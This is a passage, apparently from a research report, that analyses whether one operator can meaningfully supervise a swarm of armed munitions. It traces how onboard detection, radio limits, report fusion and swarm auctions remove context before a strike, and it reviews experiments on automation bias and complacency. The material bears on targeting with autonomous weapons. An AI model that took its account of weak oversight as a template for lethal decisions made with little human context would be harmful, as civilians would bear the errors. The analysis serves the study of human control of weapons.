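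This one experiment is limited evidence because the participants were volunteers on an online platform, the task was artificial, and the effects are patterns in averages from two small groups. Hunt and colleagues note that software could often flag a lost drone automatically, and that operators of real swarms would spend more of their time assigning tasks and handling new problems. They also consider it impractical to set one manageable swarm size for every situation, because the limit varies too much with the task and the controls.

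### Newer drones and the older limits

Many of the specific limits above date from 2004 to 2008, when researchers were simulating drones that needed more help than today's. In most of Cummings and Mitchell's groups, the operator had to arm and fire every weapon. In 2007, Cummings, Bruni and colleagues wrote that munitions that could detect targets and coordinate which one should attack were "not yet operational". Nemyx has since divided targets among drones in a live-fire test, and Pasika drones can wait over an area unattended.

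Neglect times in the formula have grown and interaction times have shrunk, so one person can probably keep more weapons in action today than the old limit of four or five, at least when nothing goes badly wrong. The more recent ScanEagle study still found serious trouble with four aircraft, but those aircraft needed a person to sort out their emergencies.

Better cameras and displays can help, but somebody still has to look at a man carrying a pipe and judge whether he is a target. If that takes 20 seconds, an operator can judge at most three possible targets a minute, whether she has four munitions or a hundred. Munitions searching a busy street may find possible targets faster than that.

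## What information is lost before it reaches the commander

Having twenty seconds to judge a sighting does an operator little good if her screen shows only a label and a percentage. Software has usually condensed the sighting several times before she sees it, and the major at headquarters may hear one sentence about it. Much of this condensing is unavoidable, because nobody could transmit and watch everything that twelve cameras record. But each step keeps only what its designers expected people to need, and once a fact is dropped, nobody further along can recover it without going back to the camera.

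### From video to a label

The video from munition 9 shows the launcher against the wall of a clinic, a queue at the clinic door and two men beside the launcher. The onboard detection software reduces the frames to a label, a score and a position, and discards the rest of the scene, including the clinic, the queue and the men.

*Semantics First, Pixels Later* (Xu, 2026) describes a system like this for surveillance drones. The operator first sends the drone a "mission card" listing the events to report, such as several people converging on one spot. Software on the drone finds people and vehicles in each frame, ignores anything that scores below 0.3, and follows the rest from frame to frame. If their movements match an event on the card, the drone sends a record that averages 25 bytes, about the length of a street address. The record gives the type of event, its start and end, its position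 on a coarse grid, its magnitude and the software's confidence. The confidence figure is uncalibrated, so 90% may not mean that the software is right nine times in ten.

The software doesn't record events that aren't on the card, however important, and it misses some that are. On the footage Xu used for development, it found about two-thirds of the listed events, and about a fifth of its reports were false. On new footage it found 58%. A small computer of the kind a drone might carry could keep up only by processing one frame in seven, and in a simulation at that rate the share of events found fell from 69% to 28%. Cheap munitions could easily have this problem, since Verbruggen notes that simple, inexpensive swarm members have weaker sensors and less processing power.

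As the software found fewer events, the accuracy of answers about quiet periods rose from 84% to 94%. A detector that misses nearly every event is still usually right when the street is quiet. The operator can't tell from an empty screen whether the street is empty or the detector has failed. Xu's design includes a "withheld" record for cases the software cannot decide, but Xu did not test how well it works.

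Battles often involve rare events and unfamiliar places. *Semantic Communications* (2026), which covers similar systems, recommends testing them under both conditions in case they discard something important.

### What fits through the radio link

The link can send only as many labels, positions and pictures as its capacity allows. For illustration, if video from one munition takes 2 megabits a second, video from twelve takes 24. If each munition instead sends one 25-byte message a second, plus a 12-byte header, all twelve need about 3.6 kilobits a second, so the video needs nearly 6,800 times as much capacity.

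If jamming cut the link to 100 kilobits a second, one second of video from all twelve munitions would take four minutes to arrive, while the twelve messages would take less than a twentieth of a second. Each munition could instead send one small still picture. At 10 kilobytes each, the twelve pictures would arrive in just under ten seconds. In veto mode with a 30-second clock, nearly a third of the operator's time would pass before she could look at all of them.

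Xu's drone sends event records first, then positions, then pictures, so when bandwidth falls, the pictures are lost first and the event records keep arriving. This order is sensible for surveillance, but the operator of an armed drone would keep receiving labels without the pictures needed to check them.

Video that does get through may be old. At 1 kilobit a second, the newest frame in Xu's tests was typically about six seconds old. A bus travelling at 30 kilometres an hour covers 50 metres in that time.

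A short message can still be more useful than heavily compressed video. Over a link of 10 kilobits a second, a language model that read the event records answered 74% of Xu's questions correctly. A related model that saw video compressed to fit the same link answered 50% correctly, and a model that received nothing answered 57% correctly. On new footage, however, the records did no better than sending nothing. Xu attributes this partly to missed events and partly to how the language model handled the records. No human operators took part, and most questions were about whether people had converged. The result therefore supports sending messages mainly when someone knows in advance what the operator will ask.

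### Merging the reports

Fusion software combines reports from several munitions into one entry for each object. It can discard the record of which munition detected what, along with any disagreement between the reports.

Suppose munition 4 scores an object as a launcher with 95% confidence, while munition 8, looking from another side, gives it 55%. If the display shows only the average, the operator sees 75%, just as she would if both munitions had given 75%. She cannot see the disagreement that would give her an obvious reason to ask what munition 8 saw. Longo (2026), in *Crisis Governance at the Joints*, warns that displays for drone swarms can smooth ambiguous areas into aggregate scores in this way. The paper reviews ideas about disaster response and includes no measurements, so it is unclear how often this happens in practice.

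Fusion can also make weak evidence look strong. Suppose a vehicle has an even chance of being a launcher, and one munition's report raises the chance to 90%. A second, independent report of the same quality would raise it to nearly 99%. But if both munitions run the same software, a drainage pipe that fools one may well fool the other. At worst the second report adds nothing and the correct figure is still 90%, which makes the risk of error about eight times the risk shown on the commander's screen.

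### From the screen to the major

Puscas explains in *Human–Machine Interfaces in Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2022) that a remote operator's sensory connection with the machine runs through its interface. The display shows the merged entry as a symbol on a map or a line in a ranked list. Different situations can appear as the same symbol.

Cook and Smallman (2013), in *Human-Centered Command and Control of Future Autonomous Systems*, found an example of this loss when they interviewed 27 experts on unmanned vehicles. Pilots of the Reaper, an American armed drone, got an alert when the aircraft was not close to its assigned altitude. Sometimes the aircraft was temporarily giving priority to speed and would correct itself. At other times the pilot had set the speed lever to save fuel, and the aircraft would not correct itself. The alert was the same in both cases, so pilots had to check other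 screens to find the cause, even though the system already had this information. These alerts concerned the aircraft and not its targets, but a target symbol could omit context in the same way. The same symbol could stand for a launcher in an empty field or one beside a clinic.

Showing more data does not reliably solve the problem. In 1988 the American warship USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner after its crew misidentified it as a fighter jet. Puscas blames an overly complex display, which gave the controllers the impression that the airliner was descending towards the ship when it was not. But she reports that many experts think simpler displays merely hide complexity from the user.

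*Generative Communications* (2026) proposes that a drone send only the target and its location, and that the ground station generate a picture of the target on a real map. The display would look complete but contain very little from the camera. According to the paper, the map keeps the picture consistent with the physical surroundings. However, a map does not show a queue outside a clinic, and an operator could easily mistake the generated street for the real one.

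The operator then looks at only some of the entries. If the software ranks them by score, a launcher at 97% goes to the top and a doubtful vehicle at 55% to the bottom, although her judgement could help most with the doubtful one. Watching the feeds directly leaves gaps too. If she looks at each of the twelve feeds for five seconds a minute, she has about a 42% chance of seeing a child who is in view on one of them for 20 seconds.

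If she then radios the major, she may report only a confirmed launcher on the north side of town. He can ask about civilians, but she can tell him about the clinic only if she opened munition 9's video, because the symbol does not show it.

### What a correct message leaves out

An attack can be wrong even when every field in the message is correct. Suppose a different order allows attacks on enemy fighters, and a munition sends "armed person, 93%". The rifle is real, but the man is a herder who carries it to protect his goats. A person watching the video might realize this from the goats and the path back to his village, but both are outside the box that the software drew around him.

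Surrender is hard to report because it is a change in what people are doing. If the launcher's crew climb down and stand beside it with their hands raised, the launcher's score may stay at 91% because it is still a launcher, even though a strike would now kill people who are surrendering.

Children may be missing from the operator's screen because they arrived after the munition sent its detection. Munition 9 sends its detection at 10:00, children arrive at 10:03, and the operator approves the attack at 10:04. The entry on her screen changes only if a munition is still watching the spot and its software reports children.

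Designers could add fields for livestock, raised hands or children. These would help in the cases they anticipated, if the software recognised those things reliably, but they might not anticipate others, such as a clinic whose sign has fallen down. With video, an operator might still misjudge the herder in a grainy thermal picture, but she would be able to see the goats.

### Why a swarm's reasons can be hard to find

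In a centrally planned group, the planning program receives messages from every munition, so all the messages it receives are in one place. A decentralised swarm may have no such place. Ekelhof and Persi Paoli (2020), in *Swarm Robotics*, explain that the algorithm runs separately on each machine and that the swarm's behaviour results from the machines' combined decisions. Once an operator has authorised an attack, the machines collectively select which of them will carry it out, using factors such as distance and payload.

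An auction is one way to decide which munition attacks. *Event-Triggered Adaptive Consensus for Multi-Robot Task Allocation* (2026) describes rescue robots that bid for each victim, based mainly on how close they are. Suppose the munitions bid for the launcher in the same way. Munition 4 is nearest and bids 0.8. Munition 8 is farther away and bids 0.5, but it is the only one that can see the queue at the clinic door. Munition 4 wins and attacks. The auction has worked as designed, but the queue didn't affect the result because each munition submits only a number.

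*Task Allocation for Autonomous Machines using Computational Intelligence and Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that most auction algorithms can divide up tasks without conflict even when the machines have inconsistent information. This is useful because it keeps a group working when communication is poor. But it also means that an auction can assign an attack among twelve munitions even if they have not all classified the target as a launcher.

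After the strike, it may be impossible to reconstruct why munition 4 attacked. Its calculations were lost when it exploded, and the view of the clinic door is on munition 8. Verbruggen explains that programmers build some randomness into swarm members so that they don't all do the same thing at once. A random number may therefore be part of the reason munition 4 attacked. If the machines coordinate by observing one another, as fish in a school do, there may be no messages to examine.

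The operator may not have understood the swarm's progress during the flight either. People often judge a swarm by physical characteristics such as its shape, but Verbruggen warns that these do not always show how well it is performing.

These problems can be avoided. A swarm can log its decisions, although a munition would have to transmit its log before it explodes. The machines can also use a consensus algorithm to agree on a consistent picture before they divide up the tasks. Both remedies use radio capacity, and saving capacity is one of the main reasons to choose a decentralised swarm.

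### How more machines can widen the view

An operator with more machines can also be better informed if software does the flying, because she is then free to study the street. Puscas reports that operators of reconnaissance drones wanted to "fly the camera", pointing it where they needed it and leaving the aircraft's movements to the software. This preference fits Verbruggen's view that supervisory control increases the operator's awareness, though she asserts this without testing it.

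*Mixed Initiative Systems for Human-Swarm Interaction* (Hussein and Abbass, 2018) reviews research in which people performed better when supervising swarms than when controlling their detailed actions. In one set of simulated foraging missions, even simple autonomous swarms did better than people who controlled the swarms' low-level actions. People were better at adapting to unstructured surroundings, however, which suggests leaving routine work to the machines and unusual surroundings to the person.

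These results are about performance, however, and a swarm can gather more objects without its supervisor learning more about any of them. Hussein and Abbass also cite a study in which people knew less about their team's actions as the robots became more autonomous, although they preferred working with the more autonomous robots. So autonomy does free the supervisor's attention, but the supervisor will not necessarily use it to study the targets.

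A more direct advantage of several cameras is that one may see what another cannot. Suppose a munition has a 50% chance of seeing the clinic door from its position. With three munitions in unrelated positions, the door is hidden from all of them only one time in eight. A second view can also correct a label. From the side, munition 4's camera shows a truck with a long tube, but munition 8's view from behind shows that the truck bed is full of plumbing supplies. And if one munition keeps watching while another attacks, the operator may see the bus arrive in time to call off the strike.

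Even the short messages can add context. Xu's drone sent one about two seconds after people began to converge. If a crowd was gathering on a feed the operator wasn't watching, this could be what she needed to know, since she might not otherwise look at that feed. The message would not show who the people were, though, and the software would miss a third or more of such gatherings.

### When pooling adds context

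Whether pooling helps depends largely on whether the cameras are pointing at the same target. If twelve munitions surround one launcher, the operator has up to twelve views to inform a single decision. If they are tracking twelve separate launchers, they collect just as much video, but she has twelve decisions to make and only one munition's view of each launcher. An armed force that adds munitions to attack more targets at once will often be in this position.

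Several views of one target add context only if one view can reveal errors in another. Using different angles, sensor types and recognition software helps. The operator also needs to see when the munitions identify the target differently, open the images behind an identification, and hold the attack while she checks them. CODE, a DARPA programme for groups of unmanned vehicles, provided some of these controls. According to Ekelhof and Persi Paoli, the vehicles recommended actions to a supervisor, who could approve them, reject them or direct the group to collect more data.

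Pooling removes context when it reduces several munitions' views to one percentage and the pictures stay on the munitions. The percentage may well be more accurate than any single munition's score. But an operator who is given only the percentage cannot see the queue at the clinic door, which one clear video feed could have shown.

The radio link limits how much video the commander can check. A link of 2 megabits a second carries only one of the twelve feeds at full quality. If the munitions have found one launcher, she can switch between their views of it before she decides. If they have found twelve and she has to decide on all of them in the same short period, she can watch only one properly and must judge the other eleven from their labels or from much poorer video.

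## Why a commander who sees less relies more on the machine

An operator who sees eleven of her twelve targets only as labels or poor video may follow the software even if she weighs the evidence perfectly, without laziness or bias, because the machine's label should count for more when her own evidence is weak. But she can weigh the label correctly only if she knows how accurate the machine is, which is hard to judge from poor evidence.

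### Weighing the evidence without bias

Suppose half the vehicles that look like this one are rocket launchers and half are civilian trucks. Before anyone examines it, the odds that it is a launcher are 1:1. The software labels both kinds of vehicle correctly 90% of the time, so it labels nine launchers correctly for every truck it mislabels as a launcher. A "launcher" label therefore raises the odds to 9:1, a 90% probability.

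The operator then looks for herself and judges that the vehicle is a civilian truck. With a clear view she is right 95% of the time, so she would call 5 of every 100 launchers and 95 of every 100 civilian trucks a civilian truck. Her judgement therefore multiplies the odds that the vehicle is a launcher by 5/95, or 1/19. The odds fall to 9:19, a 32% chance. If she approves attacks only when the chance is at least 80% by her estimate, she refuses.

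With a poor view, she might be right only 60% of the time. She again judges that the vehicle is a civilian truck, but this now multiplies the odds by 40/60. The odds fall from 9:1 to 6:1, a probability of 86%, and she approves the attack. The label, her rule and her judgement about the vehicle are the same as before, and only the picture is worse.

Under her 80% rule, looking can change her decision only if she is right more than about 69% of the time. If her view is worse than that, she approves every vehicle the software labels a launcher, whatever she sees. If she then radios the major that the launcher is "confirmed", he learns nothing, because she would have confirmed it whatever she saw, and he should still put the chance that it is a launcher at 90%.

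Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, use information theory to estimate how much a person contributes, on average, to what they and a machine do together. When they apply the model to autonomous weapons, they find that the person's contribution is often low even when the design gives that person major functions. The operator with the poor view is an extreme case because removing her would not change any attack.

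### When the machine does worse than expected

Douer and Meyer's model assumes full knowledge of how well the human and the machine perform. An operator in an unfamiliar town lacks that knowledge. The 90% figure may come from tests elsewhere, and in this town the software might be right only 60% of the time, perhaps because many local trucks carry long pipes.

In that case the label raises the odds only from 1:1 to 3:2. Her judgement through the poor view lowers them back to 1:1, so the true chance that the vehicle is a launcher is 50%. She still believes the chance is 86%, and she approves the attack.

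The table shows the chance that a vehicle is a launcher once the software has labelled it one.

| What the operator judges | Software right 90% of the time | Software right 60% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| She does not look | 90% | 60% |
| Clear view: civilian truck | 32% | 7% |
| Poor view: civilian truck | 86% | 50% |
| Clear view: launcher | 99% | 97% |
| Poor view: launcher | 93% | 69% |

Which column the commander believes affects her decision only when she has a poor view or none.

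She could quickly notice the problem by counting how often she disagrees with the software, but only if she had a clear view. She would then agree with about 86% of its proposals if it were right 90% of the time, and with about 59% if it were right 60% of the time. She could probably spot that difference within twenty or so proposals. With a poor view, those figures would be 58% and 52%, so she would need hundreds of proposals to tell the good software from the bad, and she might have only ninety minutes.

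Finding out afterwards whether the software was right would help more. *How do humans learn about the reliability of automation?* (Strickland, Farrell and colleagues, 2024) reanalysed experiments in which 240 students classified ships with the help of automated advice. After every ship, the students saw the correct answer and estimated the chance that the next piece of advice would be right. The advice's true reliability sometimes changed without warning. The students' estimates moved towards it, but they lagged and never fully caught up.

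Those students learned the correct answer immediately, all 120 to 160 times. An operator may rarely learn it, because a strike can destroy the evidence and the wreck might not be inspected.

### Shared pictures and shared mistakes

All these figures assume that the software's errors and the operator's are independent, meaning that the operator is no more likely to misread a truck when the software has misread it. This assumption is often false because both may be working from the same picture. Two munitions running the same software may likewise make the same mistake.

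Suppose the operator has a clear view and is still right 95% of the time, but all her mistakes involve vehicles that the software also misidentifies. She catches only half of the software's mistakes, instead of the 19 out of 20 she would catch if her errors were independent of the software's. When she and the software agree that a vehicle is a launcher, they are wrong about 5% of the time instead of 0.6%. If she assumes independence, she will underestimate the risk of a wrong strike by a factor of nine.

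If a commander has a poor view and makes the same errors as the software, her objections can be worthless. Suppose she sees a compressed copy of the picture that the software analysed at full quality. In the extreme case, she misidentifies every vehicle that the software misidentifies, as well as many that it gets right. Whenever they disagree, the software is therefore correct. Her best policy is to agree with it every time, but then she catches none of its mistakes.

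Douer and Meyer raise a similar case, in which everything a person knows about an event comes through the system. A soldier with binoculars, or a camera at a different angle, might be wrong more often than the software and still be more useful as a check, because their mistakes would differ from the software's.

### Complacency and the cost of checking

So far we have assumed that the operator looks at every target, but she may stop looking. In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) reported what they called the first empirical evidence of how this affects performance. In two experiments, 40 people used a flight simulator on a personal computer. They tracked a target with a joystick and managed fuel by hand while software monitored the gauges for faults.

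*Adaptive Automation and Human Performance*, an earlier report by Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues (1992), describes the method in detail for 24 participants. Each ten-minute period contained 16 faults. The software caught 14 of them in every period for some participants and 9 in every period for others. For the rest, it alternated between 14 and 9 from one period to the next. When the software missed a fault, the participant had ten seconds to notice it and press a key. The researchers had warned everyone that the software was not completely reliable.

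The people whose software alternated soon became good at catching its misses, detecting more than 80% of them after the fourth period. Those whose software performed consistently kept a low detection rate. According to the 1993 paper, their detection became substantially worse than the other group's after about 20 minutes.

It made no significant difference whether the consistent software missed 2 or 7 of 16 faults. People seem to have stopped watching because its performance was steady, even when it was poor. An operator could therefore become complacent about software that is right only 60% of the time.

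When watching the gauges was the participants' only task, they caught the misses very efficiently, and the software's reliability made no difference. This supports the worry about having one operator supervise many munitions, because each additional munition can give the operator something else to do. However, participants with several tasks may have neglected the gauges partly because the researchers had told them to focus on tracking and fuel. A gauge is also easier to read than a blurred truck, so an operator who does look at the truck can still misidentify it.

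Checking less can also be a reasonable way to use scarce time. *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* describes models in which people choose what information to look at based on how relevant it is and how much effort it takes to get. If a proper check takes 20 seconds and the software is right nine times in ten, the operator spends an average of 200 seconds checking for each mistake she has a chance to catch. If she has that much time, the checks are clearly worth it when a mistake would kill a family.

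In veto mode, the commander may not have time to check every proposal. If three arrive together, each with a 30-second limit, she can finish only one proper check before time runs out. She then has to let the other two attacks go ahead on the software's judgement or stop them without knowing whether the targets are real.

### Building a story from fragments

Looking at the picture helps less if the label has already influenced what the operator sees in it. *Guideline for the human control of weapons systems* (Sharkey, 2018), a paper for the United Nations talks on autonomous weapons, draws on the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's distinction between fast, automatic reasoning and slower, deliberate reasoning. Automatic reasoning links whatever fragments are available into a coherent story about what people are doing and why. In Sharkey's example, an observer sees people loading muckrakes onto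 a truck and concludes that they are loading rifles. People reasoning automatically also tend to accept suggestions uncritically, including a computer's suggestion of a target.

A person who sees less of the scene may therefore feel just as certain as one who sees all of it. Two men, a long tube and the label "rocket launcher" form a consistent picture. A plumber's name on the truck door would suggest that the tube was a pipe, but the name may have disappeared when the munition compressed its video.

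The operator could just as easily have made a story about plumbers from the same fragments. The label makes the difference because she reads it before she has made sense of the picture. But Sharkey is applying a general account of human thinking to targeting, and that account can't show how often trained operators make this mistake.

When they do, they count the same evidence twice. An operator who reads a blurred shape as a launcher only because she has already seen the label adds no information of her own, much like a second munition that makes the same mistakes as the first. This is another way her errors can match the software's, even if she has a separate camera.

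### Relying on a machine without trusting it

In all these cases, the operator believes the machine, or at least has no particular doubts about it. But reliance is a behavior, and it doesn't require an attitude of trust. An overloaded operator may accept advice she distrusts because she has no time to work out an alternative.

Daly (2002), in *Task Load and Automation Use in an Uncertain Environment*, tested this with 40 students from a US Air Force graduate school and officer cadets. They directed simulated aircraft against an attacking force, either by giving orders by hand, which took at least three mouse clicks each, or by accepting the software's recommendations. Half of them read beforehand that an enemy attack on the computer system had made the recommendations questionable. In each half, some participants had a heavier load, with about 2.5 times as many aircraft on both sides.

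People who had read the warning trusted the software about equally little under both loads, rating it 3.5 out of 6 under the lighter load and 3.4 under the heavier one. But they accepted 42% of its recommendations under the lighter load and 62% under the heavier one. Load made almost no difference among people who had not read the warning, who accepted 82% under the lighter load and 84% under the heavier one.

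Daly's experiment comes close to testing the claim about one person and many weapons, because the heavier load included more aircraft per person. But that load also included more attackers, so the effect of directing more aircraft cannot be separated from the effect of facing more attackers. Each group had only ten people, none with experience of the job. The recommendations were also no worse under the heavier load, because Daly's equipment could not alter them, so accepting more of them may have been sensible.

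A more recent study of working aviators also found that people's reliance on automation does not always match their trust in it. Ranes, Vogl and Atchley (2025), in *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks*, had 17 US Army aviators handle four tasks at once. They could hand any task over to automation, and a prompt suggested doing so when their performance dropped. How much they said they trusted the automation did not predict how much they used it, but they were more likely to follow the prompts when their workload was higher.

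The aviators also used the automation about as much when it was 70% reliable as when it was 90% reliable. Reliability might have mattered little to them, but they also had little time to notice the difference, because each trial lasted only about five minutes. Using the automation improved their scores, so following the prompts was probably often the right decision.

Trust doesn't necessarily make people careless. *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation* tested how well people in simulated air traffic control resolved aircraft conflicts that the automation had missed. Participants were 1.75 times less likely to resolve such a conflict for each one-unit rise in workload above their own usual level, and 1.36 times more likely for each one-unit rise in trust. These are correlations, and people may well trust a machine more when they are coping well. Still,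 an armed force that tried to prevent complacency by making operators distrust the software might leave the main problem, their workload, unsolved.

### Rejecting good advice

Seeing less can also make an operator rely on the machine less. In the first example, the operator required 80% confidence to approve an attack. If she requires 95% instead, she needs a better view, because the software's label and a poor view that agrees with it together give her only 93%. In approval mode, with this stricter rule and twelve grainy feeds, she would refuse every proposal, including the correct ones.

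False alarms can have the same effect. Suppose only one vehicle in twenty is a launcher, which is more realistic for a town than one in two. If the software is right 90% of the time, about two-thirds of the vehicles it labels as launchers will not be launchers, because there are so many civilian trucks to mislabel. *Humans and Automation* explains that people commonly neglect automation because of false alarms, often because designers ignored how rare the real thing would be. Misses are harder to notice. *Type of automation failure* (2004) found that false alarms reduced people's trust significantly more than misses did, and that people often thought a system was less reliable than it was.

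A single visible error can substantially lower an operator's estimate of a machine's reliability. According to *Decision-making efficiency with aided information*, people may expect automation to be flawless, so they judge its mistakes harshly. Strickland and colleagues report that the latest result has a large effect on people's estimates of reliability. In one of the simple learning models they tested, a person's estimate moves part of the way towards each new result. If it moves a fifth of the way towards zero after an error, an estimate of 90% falls to 72%.

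That is enough to reverse her behaviour in the first example. With a poor view and an estimate of 90%, she approved everything the software labelled a launcher. At 72%, she refuses everything, even when she also thinks the vehicle is a launcher, because the combined chance is just over 79%. She won't approve again until she sees the software get something right, but if she refuses every attack, she may never find out which vehicles were launchers.

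A heavy workload can make operators rely on automation more or less. *Understanding Is Key* describes research with a simulated pasteurisation plant in which people turned to unreliable automation when they could no longer manage the plant by hand. But overloaded operators are more likely to stop using automation if its mistake gives them more work. An operator might therefore accept a doubtful label because she is busy, then ignore the software for the rest of the mission after it sends three munitions to a scrapyard and she has to call them back.

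Ignoring the software is a mistake only if its advice is good. *Decision-making efficiency with aided information* cites research suggesting that when automation is less than about 70–75% reliable, people may do worse with it than without it. An operator who gives up on the software after one visible error may well be right to do so in the town where it is correct 60% of the time, but doing the same in a town where it is correct 90% of the time could let a launcher escape and fire. With only poor pictures to go on, she can't easily tell how reliable the software is in the town she is watching.

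## Reliance on machine advice in experiments and in combat

In experiments, researchers plant errors in the machine's advice and can count how often people follow them, whereas an operator with weapons over an unfamiliar town may never learn which of the software's labels were wrong. In the experiments closest to targeting, most people resisted most of the wrong advice. But nearly all of these experiments gave each person a fixed number of machines, so they are weak evidence about whether someone supervising twelve munitions follows wrong advice more often than someone supervising one. Errors have also occurred under the pressure of combat, but in most cases several things went wrong at once, so it is hard to tell how much reliance on the machine contributed.

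### Friend or enemy in ten seconds

In the largest experiment, reported in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023), Horowitz and Kahn showed pictures of aircraft to about 9,000 adults, a thousand in each of nine countries. Participants decided from a few visible features whether each aircraft belonged to their own country or to an enemy. They did five practice rounds with feedback, then ten rounds with only seven or ten seconds to answer and without seeing the whole aircraft.

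After most answers, a teammate suggested an identification, and the participant could switch to it. The teammate was either an AI or a human analyst, and Horowitz and Kahn described it as either extensively tested or still in testing. They decided at random whether each suggestion was right, so about half were wrong under either description.

Participants changed their answers after 23% of the suggestions. They changed their answers after AI advice about 3.5 percentage points more often in the five harder rounds than in the easier ones. This supports the third link in the chain, that people with less context rely more on the machine, but the effect is small and was about as large when the adviser was human. The harder rounds also came last, so tiredness may explain part of it.

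Switching was often reasonable. Participants identified only 53% of the practice aircraft correctly, when guessing would have got them 50%, and someone who is guessing loses nothing by taking advice. But even those who got every practice aircraft right switched after 18% of AI suggestions, compared with just over 25% for those who got none right.

Knowing a little about AI seemed to make people more willing to follow it. The estimated chance of switching answers after AI advice was 20% for people with the least knowledge and experience of AI, 25% for those in the middle and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn attribute the middle group's higher rate to the overconfidence of people who know only a little. These figures combine switches to right answers with switches to wrong ones, so they measure the AI's influence, not how much harm it did.

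### The same test with army cadets

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, in May 2025. They compared the cadets with 702 members of the public of similar age and education from the earlier experiment. In the easier rounds, where the picture showed enough to check the answer, the cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9% of trials and the public in 9.0%.

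Those percentages understate how often people gave in, because they include trials in which the AI was right. Kahn and colleagues estimated rates of 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the public when they looked only at trials with wrong advice and adjusted for differences such as age and practice scores.

Even the higher figures include trials in which the person had already made the same mistake as the AI and so had no right answer to abandon. The cadets got 77% of the practice aircraft right. If they did equally well in the easier rounds, they abandoned a right answer about 11% of the time when the AI disagreed with it. The same rough calculation gives 35% for the public, who got 52% right in practice.

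An operator who resembled these cadets would therefore stick to a correct judgement about nine times in ten. But the cadets had the advantage of giving their own answers before they saw the advice, while her screen shows the label first. They also judged one aircraft at a time, while she has eleven other munitions to think about.

The cadets responded more than the public did to how the researchers described the adviser. They switched in 8.5% of cases when it was described as well tested and in 4.6% when it was described as still in testing. Kahn and colleagues count this as good calibration, and it would be in a unit with honest test results, but in the experiment the adviser was wrong just as often under both descriptions. The cadets were relying on a description that did not reflect the adviser's accuracy, and an operator could do the same after hearing that her software scored 90% in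 trials somewhere else.

Kahn and colleagues report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of trials, which would make underuse a much bigger problem than overuse, but that figure is probably far too high. The cadets should have had about 524 easier trials with AI advice of any kind, and the analysis includes nearly all of them (516), so it appears to include trials in which the cadet had already given the right answer and the AI agreed. These cadets had no reason to switch, but the method would count keeping their answer as rejecting the advice. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that people may have kept their answers for reasons other than distrust.

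The comparison between cadets and civilians is more convincing, because the difference remained after adjustment for practice scores and knowledge of AI. West Point's training may explain the gap, though the experiment cannot show that. The two groups took the test three years apart, and fewer than half of the invited cadets completed it. Cadets are also students, and Kahn and colleagues call for similar tests of non-commissioned officers and of mid- and late-career officers, who might do better or worse.

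### Wrong strikes with four drones

In the aircraft test, a person who trusted bad advice got a picture wrong. *Mitigation of Human Supervisory Control Wait Times through Automation Strategies* (Mitchell, Cummings and Sheridan, 2005) reports an MIT simulation in which people supervising four armed drones let them destroy targets that headquarters had cancelled. Nine of the 12 participants were serving US Air Force officers or officers in training. The experiment later supplied waiting times for the fan-out formula.

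During each half-hour session, intelligence messages removed some targets from the list. The messages appeared in red, with a sound, and the operator had to make sure that no drone attacked the removed targets. The drones still destroyed eight of them, one in the quieter sessions and seven in the busier ones. Each operator nominally had two chances to make this mistake in the quieter session and three in the busier one, so the error rate rose from about 4% to about 19%.

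Everyone had four drones throughout, and the busier session differed only in how often events forced a new plan. This suggests that the pace of change can cause wrong strikes even when the number of weapons stays the same.

The four versions of the software did not differ significantly in the number of these wrong strikes, although the report's summary states that veto mode had more. The groups that seemed to make more mistakes were the veto group and the group with the simplest software, which required operators to arm and fire every weapon themselves. An operator who has forgotten a cancellation can make the mistake by firing the weapon herself or by failing to stop the machine.

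The veto group also got the highest scores for understanding the current situation, but the scoring may have favored that group. Mitchell and colleagues based the scores partly on how long drones waited at targets because the operator had lost track of them. Software that fires by itself shortens that wait whether or not the operator knows what is going on, so the high scores may not be good evidence against the claim that automation leaves people less aware.

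### Missile planning aids

Cummings and colleagues describe two displays for assigning missiles to missions. The first listed the missiles' capabilities and the missions' requirements and did simple filtering. The second presented the information graphically and used a search program to narrow the options. In preliminary results, military users said that the first display was too much work and that the second did not show enough detail for them to understand the problem fully.

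These were users' opinions, and the account does not include a count of the bad assignments users accepted. Still, they illustrate a difficulty in giving one person more weapons to supervise, because the display that saved the most effort was also the one that left users unsure what they were agreeing to.

### Changing the number of machines

None of these experiments both varied the number of machines on its own and measured how often people accepted wrong advice. The table also includes three experiments from earlier sections that did vary the number.

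| Experiment | Source | Machines per person | Number varied? | Acceptance of wrong advice measured? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Redirecting missiles | Cummings and colleagues | 8, 12 or 16 | Yes | No; performance and situation awareness |
| Monitoring aircraft health | Porat and colleagues | 5 to 20 | Yes | No; time to find faults |
| Directing simulated aircraft | Daly | More under the heavier load | Yes, but together with the number of attackers | No; acceptance of recommendations in general |
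| Four armed drones | Mitchell and colleagues | 4 | No | Partly; strikes on cancelled targets |
| Aircraft recognition, public | Horowitz and Kahn | One aircraft at a time | No | Partly; mostly all changes of answer |
| Aircraft recognition, cadets | Kahn and colleagues | One aircraft at a time | No | Yes |

One result in the health-monitoring study counts against the claim. When the display marked abnormal readings, five experienced operators typically noticed a fault in about five seconds, whether they supervised five aircraft or ten. But they were relying on software to pick out the readings that mattered, and the researchers did not report testing what would happen if the markings were wrong.

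An experiment by Ruff and colleagues, which Porat and colleagues summarise, may have come closest to the missing test. It tested how many simulated vehicles one person could control while finding targets, with different levels of automation and decision aids of different quality. People performed better in approval mode than in veto mode or under manual control. That is encouraging for approval mode, but Porat and colleagues' summary does not include how often people accepted wrong advice.

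A direct test would take fairly little time. Researchers could give officers one munition or twelve, keep the number of proposed targets per minute the same, and mislabel one target in ten. If officers accepted 8% of the wrong labels with one munition and 16% with twelve, the researchers would need about 260 wrong labels in each condition, and so about 2,600 proposals, to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. At 20 seconds per proposal, that is roughly 14 hours of judging targets per condition, shared among all the officers. The test would need somewhat more time than this because one officer's decisions tend to resemble each other. For comparison, the four-drone experiment offered about 60 chances for a wrong strike in total.

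### Patriot in 2003

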